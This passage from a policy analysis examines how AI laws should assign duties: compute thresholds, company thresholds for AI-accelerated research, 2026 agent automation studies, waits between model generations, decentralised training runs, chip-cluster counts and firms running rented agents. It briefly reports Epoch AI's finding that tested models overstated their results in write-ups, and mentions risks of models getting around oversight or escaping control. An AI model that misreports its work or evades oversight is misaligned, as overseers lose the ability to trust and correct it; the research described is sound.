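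The Commission could settle much of this by applying the exception only if a person has examined the results and chosen between real alternatives. Providers would then have to record who made the main design decisions. Some would still treat the review as a formality, but an inspector could at least ask the reviewer what the experiments showed.

California's definition of a frontier model lists the training run and later modifications to the model, but not exploratory experiments. Replacing researchers with AI agents would therefore probably not change the compute total under that definition.

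### A model designed by a covered model

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related problem. Suppose the law covers a developer's model because of its training compute. The developer uses that model to discover a much more efficient architecture, or basic model design, and then trains a new model with that architecture, using too little compute to reach the threshold. Should the law cover the new model because a covered model designed it? They also ask whether the answer should change if people or smaller models did much of the work, and whether coverage should pass on again if the new model designs another.

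Suppose the first model took 2×10^26 operations and the new architecture matches its ability with a tenth of the compute. The new model would take 2×10^25 operations, so California would not treat it as a frontier model even though it is as capable as the first. After another tenfold improvement, the next model would take 2×10^24 operations and fall below the European threshold too. Inherited coverage would keep both later models subject to the law.

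But inheritance has no natural end, because if the developer published the architecture, a university that used it would also have a model descended from a covered one. Within a few years, almost every new model might have such an ancestor, and the compute threshold would no longer separate covered models from others. Someone would also have to decide how much of a design came from the covered model, which is no easier than dividing the credit between an OpenAI researcher and Codex.

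Ball and Ramakrishnan use the question to show how hard compute thresholds will be to administer, but they do not answer it. They expect compute to become a worse proxy if automated research finds architectures that need less of it. Their own spending threshold avoids the question within one company because it covers the developer, regardless of which model designed the next one. It does not resolve the question when the developer rents the model that does the design work. If B's agents use company D's model to find the new architecture, D may be above the spending threshold and B below it.

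A limited form of inheritance might work. A new model could inherit coverage only if its developer, or an affiliate, had trained the covered model that did most of the design work, and only for a fixed period such as two years. This would exclude universities that read about the architecture later, and it would exclude B unless D owned it.

### Thresholds on a company's speed

A threshold based on how fast a company's models are improving is easier to apply than one based on who had each idea. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have safety policies with thresholds of roughly the first kind.

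Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May, as current. In version 3.1, at the start of April, it clarified that the research threshold meant a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement.

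| Company | Threshold based on speed | Threshold based on replacing staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities improve twice as fast, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change | A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost |
| Google | The company has used a model to accelerate AI development, with progress well above historical rates | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
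| OpenAI | High: the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Critical: the model is a research agent better than human scientists |

A company could truthfully report that agents had doubled its research productivity and still be below Anthropic's threshold, because doubling productivity can fall well short of doubling progress. Suppose half of a company's progress comes from buying more chips and half from better research. If agents double research output, overall progress rises by only 50%, because the contribution from chips stays the same. Research output would have to triple to double overall progress. The real relationship is more complicated, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

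Under the policy, the pace has doubled when one year brings gains that would have taken two years at the baseline rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic has two baselines: the progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company that doubled its progress only by hiring more people and buying more chips would not meet the threshold.

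In a filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, these statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. In this case, the threshold applies to the firm, though it may not apply to any model the firm has released.

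This kind of threshold is hard to check from outside. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny for a measure that depends on guessing how fast research would have gone without AI. The November decision is even harder to assess because it relies on forecasts, some of which Anthropic kept METR from publishing.

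A company that waited for measured results would always act late, because its next models would already be in development by the time a faster trend appeared in test scores. Forecasts are therefore a reasonable basis for a safety policy, but a poor one for a legal duty that a company wants to avoid, since an optimistic assumption could postpone the duty for months.

Google's speed threshold also describes a company more than a model, because it depends on what Google has done with the model. The same weights might never meet it at another company. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated with workflows "rather than the model alone", so it asks for less costly protection of the weights than it does at full automation. Google also allows its own rate of progress as evidence, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than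 it does. For other dangers, a tester has to assume that outsiders might try harder than Google to draw out an ability.

OpenAI still assigns its threshold to models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI tested whether the models could find the cause of failed experiments, write faster programs for its chips and reduce the time needed to train a small language model. These tests measure what a model can do, but the threshold concerns how much the model helps OpenAI's researchers. Infobae reports a survey that comes closer to measuring that help, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a 2024 model. The survey is strong evidence about what these researchers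 find useful, though it does not measure how much faster they work.

### How a company's threshold gets legal force

These thresholds began as voluntary commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks then served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with that framework. The law sets no capability threshold of its own, but it can make a company's own threshold legally binding in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about compliance.

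The company keeps much of the control over that line. It can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may also be able to leave research speed out of the framework, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. Faster research could lead to any of these but is not on the list. The closest requirement is that the framework address risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

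Developers have also separated what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It applies the relevant parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. In a suit, the Attorney General would probably start with the document the developer published to satisfy the act, so a research threshold that appears only in a voluntary policy might have no force under SB 53, even if the company advertises it prominently.

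Another mismatch is that SB 53 requires a framework for the developer's frontier models, whereas Anthropic's speed threshold concerns a trend across models. If Anthropic's compliance framework included that threshold, the company would have to explain which models the resulting safeguards applied to. It could avoid this by applying the safeguards to all its research, as it plans to do with some measures. Zinner describes a plan to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

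For now, the November announcement may carry more legal weight under securities law than under SB 53. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, but investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus. Their claim would concern their money, not public safety.

### What agents did in 2026

A regulator who wanted to know how far a company had automated its research could look at three different studies from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

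The success rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with planning experiments and research judgement, and that their seemingly finished work can need a lot of correction.

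Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the mix probably changed between March and October. OpenAI acknowledges that this may explain part of the rise. The change could also have hidden some improvement, if researchers gave harder tasks to better agents.

OpenAI's figures on use are less open to this objection. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in October, compared with about 0.5 in May. An agent workday is eight hours of continuous work by one agent. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

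All of this describes OpenAI as an organisation, with its own staff, tools and projects. A company that rented the same model could get very different results. This focus is useful to a regulator interested in the firm, but hours of agent work don't measure progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the company's warning that tasks which are hard to automate could slow research as they take up a larger share of the work. If agents can do 40 percent of a project instantly, the project still takes 60 percent as long as before, which makes it 1.67 times as fast. To double its speed, they would have to eliminate half the original time.

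The measured pace of AI progress has changed less than the use of agents. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17 percent higher, and the two figures cover different periods, so the difference is only weak evidence of acceleration.

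Google DeepMind's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model shows the same contrast. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists and the company's records of code changes. AI writes more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of proposed changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, but people still had to contribute to the other 88 percent or so. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

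Google DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. The 30 percent increase in pace was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin nevertheless said that the company was entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. These statements can both be true if the company's models help to build the next ones but do not yet make the whole process much faster.

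A regulator could use the 88 percent figure to see how much human involvement remains at Google DeepMind, but not how much people contribute, since a person may have redesigned a change or corrected one line. The company could also lower the figure quickly by letting agents submit simple changes on their own, even if the model had not improved. A survey of a dozen senior people helps to interpret such figures, though all the respondents work for the company.

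Epoch AI tested models outside a developer's research organisation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each had a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

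This is the most useful of the three studies for judging a model, because no researcher was there to suggest the idea. It reveals less about a firm, whose staff could have rejected a bad approach early. It also covers only one invention and models that are no longer the latest. The test loses much of its value once the answer is in the training data, so a regulator would need new, unpublished methods, most of which belong to the companies it is examining.

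The company figures, like the usage records that a regulator could collect from A and B, are better suited to regular reports than to a trigger, because a firm that faced new duties at a certain level could easily divide or label its work differently. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Such a law should first define the indicators, since OpenAI counts tasks by how long a person would need to do them and Google DeepMind counts changes to code.

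### A wait between generations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but has proposed a rule that would directly limit the speed of research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give people time to examine the new model before it influenced its successor.

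The idea fits a change in Anthropic's policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now treats the pace of research separately from safeguards on individual models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic also wrote in its filings that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

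A fixed wait would slow development proportionally more as research accelerated. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every 180 days. If a 90-day wait stopped all work, the cycle would grow to 270 days, an increase of 50%. If automation had already cut the cycle to 90 days, the same wait would double it to 180. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

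The proposal depends on models coming in distinct generations, so that a regulator can identify a much stronger model and the date when the wait begins. A developer that released a slightly better version every two weeks might never have a model much stronger than the one before. The rule would need to compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the last model that outsiders had examined, so that small improvements added up.

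The rule also has to define help. Writing the code for a training run and producing data for it clearly count. It is less clear whether a new model is helping when it answers a researcher's question about statistics or summarises a meeting. A ban on all internal use would be simple to check, but it would stop the company from using the model for a great deal of ordinary work. A ban limited to research would be less disruptive, but inspectors would have to examine what the agents did, using the same kinds of records needed to tell an agent's lessons from a researcher's.

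Finally, the wait is designed for cases where the same company trains both models. Suppose D finishes a much stronger model and releases it to customers at once. If the rule binds only D, its researchers must wait 90 days, while B's agents can immediately use the model to design B's next one. Delaying the release to everyone would prevent this, but it would also keep the model from hospitals and other customers who do no AI research. A narrower solution is to require D to forbid customers from using the model for AI development during the wait. D would then have to identify from their requests which customers were building models, and B could make that difficult by dividing the work among several accounts.

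## Projects with many owners and small firms with rented AI

The rules described so far work best when one company trains a model on its own chips and sells access to it. They work less well when hundreds of volunteers train a model together, or when five people run thousands of agents on a rented model. In such cases, a regulator who relies on any of the usual units, including the computing cluster, can identify the wrong party or nobody at all.

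### How many owners can train one model

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so developers normally link them with very fast cables. Ordinary internet connections are much too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that computers with typical home upload speeds would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 if they exchanged every update in full.

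Decentralised projects have two main ways of reducing this traffic. In one, each participant keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a while on a share of the data. The participants then exchange compressed summaries of how their copies have changed, average the changes and start the next round from the same point. In the run that produced INTELLECT-1, participants trained separately for about 38 minutes in each round and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. The other method splits the model. Each participant holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next, so a gaming computer can take part without holding the whole model.

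The compute figures in the table come from the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 at a time, by approval |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 FLOP | By approval |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | About 20, open to anyone with the hardware |
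| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 FLOP | 330 contributed machines, open to anyone |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its run as the largest of its kind in both compute and model size. The formula supports the compute claim, although Epoch AI's range for the largest earlier runs goes up to 6×10^23 FLOP. On model size, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025, and *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes an early training run for a model with 100 billion. Parameter counts alone do not show which run was largest, because a big model trained on little data can take less compute than a smaller one trained on a lot.

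The number of owners is also uncertain. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants in Covenant-72B, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, while 0G Labs mentions 70 contributors. Both counts may be right, because participants could come and go during the training run.

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that pace continued, a decentralised run would pass the EU threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and California's within two years. Epoch AI thinks such projects could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but doubts that they will catch up with the leading companies this decade. For comparison, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home,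 running at its peak speed, would perform 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

A decentralised run also uses its compute less efficiently. Epoch AI cites research in which splitting a run among eight participants had the same effect as dividing its compute by 1.5. If that pattern held up to 10,000 participants, they would need about 6×10^25 FLOP to match an ordinary run of 10^25. Judging their model by a compute threshold would therefore overstate what it could do.

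Covenant-72B already raises the question of who is responsible at the EU's lower threshold. It generates language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so under the European Commission's guidelines it would normally be a general-purpose model. If it is on the EU market, it needs a provider. Covenant AI released it under an open licence, which removes some documentation duties, but a provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

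### Who the developer is

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the chips and nobody coordinates the run centrally. A law that counts compute by model or developer can easily handle distributed training. When Google DeepMind (2026) trains a model across distant data centres, Google is the developer and the compute from all the sites goes into one total.

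Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project was yet fully decentralised. Both open runs of 2026 still had an organiser. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator scored participants' contributions and chose which to use in each round. Covenant AI also did the last stage of fine-tuning itself. Pluralis Research split its model into seven stages so that no participant would ever hold all the weights. But *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a single gatekeeper that admitted machines to the run, checked their software and assigned them to stages. Pluralis also hosted the services that saved and monitored the model.

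In both cases, the organiser is the best candidate for the developer. It chose the design and data and released the model under its own name, which is close to the EU's definition of a provider. The contributors resemble suppliers of computing power. Someone who lends a graphics card for a week cannot test the finished model for dangerous abilities or write a plan for managing them.

It is harder to tell who controls the network. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital currency. In April 2026, a month after the model's technical report appeared, Covenant AI left the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept authority over a network that was supposed to have no single controller, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending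 subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied part of this. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* explains that only a small group of key-holders can upgrade the blockchain, and that Steeves has published a plan for full decentralisation by about December 2027.

A regulator could hold Covenant AI responsible for Covenant-72B because it designed the model, or the key-holders because they may have been able to change the system that paid the participants. The designer is the better choice for duties such as testing and documentation, but an order to stop a run might have to go to both.

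American law would be less certain if such a run passed 10^26 operations. California's test is whether a person "has used" that much computing power. An organiser could argue that the participants used it, each on their own machines. But a developer that rents chips from a cloud company also uses hardware it does not own, and the organiser decides what the participants' chips calculate, much as that developer does with rented chips. New York's phrase about persons acting in concert would make it easier to add up the contributions, but it might also make every volunteer part of a frontier developer.

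Thresholds based on revenue or research spending would probably not cover the organiser. Like other developers that give their models away, it may have almost no revenue, and the participants' electricity and chips do not appear in its accounts as research spending.

If a future network had no organiser at all, the law could still apply to companies that offered the finished model to the public. But there would be nobody to notify regulators before training began, and perhaps nobody able to withdraw the model. Kryś and colleagues point out this gap, which developers of decentralised AI have also recognised without finding a clear solution.

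### Counting chips instead of companies

A regulator who cannot identify a developer may still be able to find the chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 treated large computing clusters as a separate unit, and required anyone who acquired, built or possessed one to report its location and capacity. It defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the speed developers commonly quote for AI training. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

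The order counted linked sites separately. Suppose a company had two data centres in neighbouring towns, each capable of 6×10^19 operations per second, and trained one model on both. Neither site would have been a reportable cluster, because only their combined capacity exceeded the threshold. The separate threshold of 10^26 operations for a model could still have covered the training run.

A data centre above the threshold counted as one cluster no matter how many customers rented parts of it, and the company that possessed the cluster had to report it. This is reasonable for a register of hardware, but the register doesn't show whether the chips are training one large model or serving 300 small businesses.

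The most detailed current proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. To make these limits enforceable, it would also ban clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have about one six-thousandth of the capacity threshold in Biden's order.

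The treaty's definition covers linked sites much more fully. It counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a task together. The last condition has no minimum speed, so it can include a run over the ordinary internet.

Both open runs of 2026 would have been covered clusters. Each participant in Covenant-72B brought eight B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so each would have exceeded the threshold alone. The contributors to Pluralis-8B mostly had consumer hardware, and each would have been far below the threshold. Together they had about 40 H100-equivalents, judging by the run's speed and efficiency. The definition would count their hardware as one cluster because they worked on one model, so a volunteer with a single gaming computer would belong to a cluster that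 had to be in a monitored facility.

The definition does not mention owners or customers. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers with eight H100 chips each in the same building. These form a covered cluster even if three unrelated companies own them and none has ever trained a model. This is partly deliberate for a treaty, since inspectors would look at what the chips were doing and would not have to trust a customer's description. The same definition would be far too broad for a law that used it to impose company-wide safety duties.

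Capacity limits work by making large runs slow. At full speed, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans a run, but only about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which it requires approval. Limiting the number of chips therefore helps enforce the ban fairly well but does little to enforce the approval rule, so the treaty would need other ways to detect smaller unapproved runs.

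A law can also count chips by country. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes an American export rule from January 2025 that would have limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips unless the buyers met security requirements. Such a quota applies to a country's total, however many sites or customers share the chips. The Commerce Department dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

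These counts give little information about a customer who uses several clouds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a cloud company's billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long, but only on that company's cloud. To add up one customer's computing, a regulator would need records from all the companies in a common format and a way to recognise the same customer in each.

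### Five people and five thousand agents

None of the counts so far include a small firm that rents its AI. Suppose company E has five employees, who direct 5,000 agents running on company D's model. Company E has never trained a model, owns no chips and earns $3 million a year. If its agents work day and night, they work as many hours each month as about 22,000 full-time employees, though an agent's hour may be worth much more or less than a person's.

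Counting the agents' computation as training would not change the result. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and each agent handles 50 tokens a second, each agent uses 10^13 FLOP per second. All 5,000 agents use about 1.6×10^24 FLOP in a year, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Company E is still subject to ordinary law. It commits a crime if it directs its agents to hack into a bank, and EU rules on high-risk uses apply if it sells a recruitment tool in the EU. But the amount its operation can do does not create a duty to assess that operation in advance.

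The case for leaving this duty with D is that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and they have the staff, the test results and the ability to change the models. One improvement to D's safeguards protects the public against all of D's customers at once. D can also see unusual activity on its service and close an account. Caputo values existing rules on frontier AI partly because they place the burden on the large companies that can best bear it rather than on users. American federal policy in 2026 also begins with the model. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models".

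D's burden grows with how much the law requires it to know. If D were liable for every way customers organise their agents, it would have to inspect their work closely, including a law firm's confidential documents or a rival's research, and it would probably refuse customers whose work it did not understand. The approach also depends on customers continuing to use the model through D. If D had released the model's weights, E could run them on rented chips and D would see nothing.

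Caputo's own analysis points to another weakness. He argues that rules focused on a few large developers relied on pre-training being the main source of new abilities, and that the field becomes more diffuse when abilities come from elsewhere, such as longer reasoning or better agents. He wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest training runs. Training runs have kept growing since then, but his argument does not depend on that growth stopping. Company E gets its abilities from a large training run and from how it organises 5,000 copies of the resulting model, and only E controls how the copies are organised.

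A threshold on use would apply to E directly. It could count the computation a customer uses each month, the money it spends on AI services or the number of agents it runs at once. Computation is probably the best of these measures. A customer can merge several agents into one without doing less work, and falling prices would let a fixed sum buy more ability each year. Providers already measure use for billing. Lawmakers would still have to revise the threshold as models became more efficient.

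The drawback is that most heavy users are harmless. A company that translates old newspapers may use as much computation as one that searches for flaws in other people's software. If 1,000 firms were above the line and five did something dangerous, the other 995 would write unnecessary safety plans, and the regulator would have 1,000 plans to read. Many firms would be as small as E, where one person doing paperwork for a month takes up a fifth of the firm's working time that month. A firm that ran an open model on its own chips would have no provider to measure its use, so it would have to measure its own.

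The law should probably divide duties unequally between D and its customers. D should keep the main duties, including testing what large teams of agents can do with its model. A customer whose use exceeds a high threshold should have a few light ones, such as confirming who owns it, naming a person responsible for the agents and keeping their logs. Heavier duties should depend on what the agents do, such as computer security work or the design of biological experiments, because the amount of use is a poor guide to that. These duties would not stop a determined criminal, but investigators would at least know whom to ask and have records to read.

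### Whose agents are they?

The same question arises for companies A and B, whose 40 staff also run several thousand agents on D's model. Which company the agents belong to depends on what a law counts.

The agents' computation mostly does not count toward anyone's training compute. When it does, as when the agents produce private training data, it counts toward the model that benefits. That model may be A's or B's, but the computation never counts toward D's model merely because D supplied the agents.

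Under a revenue threshold, the agents count toward D, because the rent is D's income. The rent is a cost for A and B, and it counts toward the two firms' research spending if the agents do AI research. It is probably already part of the $600 million and $500 million that they spend each year. A law that counts clusters would assign the data centre to whoever possesses it, which could be D or a cloud company that D rents from.

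A use threshold should assign agents to the company that directs them. Suppose A and B together run 5,000 agents, as E does. The agents use about 1.3×10^23 FLOP a month, and the legal threshold is 10^23. If A's staff direct 60 percent of the agents and B's staff direct the rest, A uses 7.8×10^22 and B uses 5.2×10^22, so neither crosses the threshold alone. A clause on affiliates would add the two figures because one owner controls both companies. The law should not assign agents by the name on the contract, since A could sign for all of them while B's staff gave most of the instructions.

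In most cases, responsibility for harm also depends on who directs the AI. If B's staff tell an agent to test a network and it damages a hospital's computers, B is the natural defendant. D should also be held responsible if the agent ignored a clear limit because of a fault in the model. A would not be responsible unless its own staff were involved or a shared plan had made its work inseparable from B's.

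### Thousands of firms, one model

Treating every firm as a separate actor can also hide how much the firms have in common. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI to approve payments, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given month. If they use unrelated systems, about ten fail each month, and the others can help absorb the damage. If they all use one model and the failure comes from a flaw in that model, none fail in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the remaining month. The number of firms and the average number of failures are the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous for the banking system.

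Competition law has dealt with a similar problem for years, because rivals often buy the same pricing software. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system. Its administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts, and the software then applied it. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in fixing prices unless it objected publicly, told the authorities or showed by other evidence that it had not taken part. The court also held that sending the message was not enough to prove that every agency had read it.

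American courts have also required more than shared software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program. A federal appeals court ruled for the hotels. The guests had not alleged that the program pooled the hotels' confidential information, and each hotel could ignore the program's recommendations.

In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software for setting rents, over such pooling. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases and received recommendations based on one another's figures. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data to set current rents, and to train its models on such data only when it was at least a year old. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further than the earlier cases.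 It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices, and it bans using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

These rules treat the customers as separate companies and depend on a link between them, such as a known instruction or shared private data. The travel agencies remained separate businesses that could each defend themselves, and a hotel did not become responsible for its rivals by choosing the same supplier.

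Economic research suggests that this can miss some of the harm. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and inferred from price changes which had adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models soon set prices above competitive levels, although nobody had told them to cooperate. But small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected the prices, so firms that use the same model may not behave alike.

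The case for looking beyond agreements is stronger for safety than for prices. Two hotels may charge the same because they face the same costs, and punishing them for that would be unfair. Firms can also share a flaw without any agreement, but a regulator can respond by requiring more of their common supplier, without accusing anyone. The EU's AI Act already has a rule of this kind. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, it considers the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model.

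That rule keeps the model as the unit and counts the firms that depend on it. This combination is right for the problem, although the number of users is only a rough measure of dependence. A failure in a model that runs 50 electricity networks could do far more harm than one in a model that 10,000 shops use to write advertisements. The EU's financial rules come closer to measuring dependence, because their criteria also include how important a technology supplier's services are and how easily banks could replace it.

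### Four cases against four units

The table assumes that any newly trained model exceeds the relevant compute threshold. "Group" means a rule that adds up companies under common control.

| Case | Model | Developer | Corporate group | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent owners train one model | **Caught:** the model, through its organiser. **Missed:** a network without one | **Caught:** an organiser with enough money. **Missed:** one with little revenue or spending. **Wrongly caught:** volunteers, if the law treats them all as one developer | **Missed:** the project as a whole, since its members have no common owner | **Missed:** the network, under Biden's order. **Wrongly caught:** volunteers with one machine, under the draft treaty |
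| One cloud has several sites and many customers | **Caught:** a customer's large model, wherever it trains | **Caught:** the customer that trains it, if its revenue or spending is high enough | **Caught:** the cloud company's own AI laboratory, with the cloud revenue added | **Caught:** the operator. **Missed:** linked sites below Biden's line. **Wrongly caught:** unrelated small customers in one building, under the draft treaty |
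| A small firm runs thousands of rented agents | **Caught:** D. **Missed:** the firm | **Caught:** D. **Missed:** the firm | **Missed:** the firm, even if a large company owns it | **Caught:** the data centre's operator. **Missed:** the firm |
| Thousands of firms depend on one model | **Caught:** D. **Missed:** the shared dependence, unless the law counts users as the EU can | **Caught:** D. **Missed:** the shared dependence | **Missed:** the shared dependence, since the firms have different owners | **Caught:** the operators. **Missed:** a flaw common to several data centres that run the same model |
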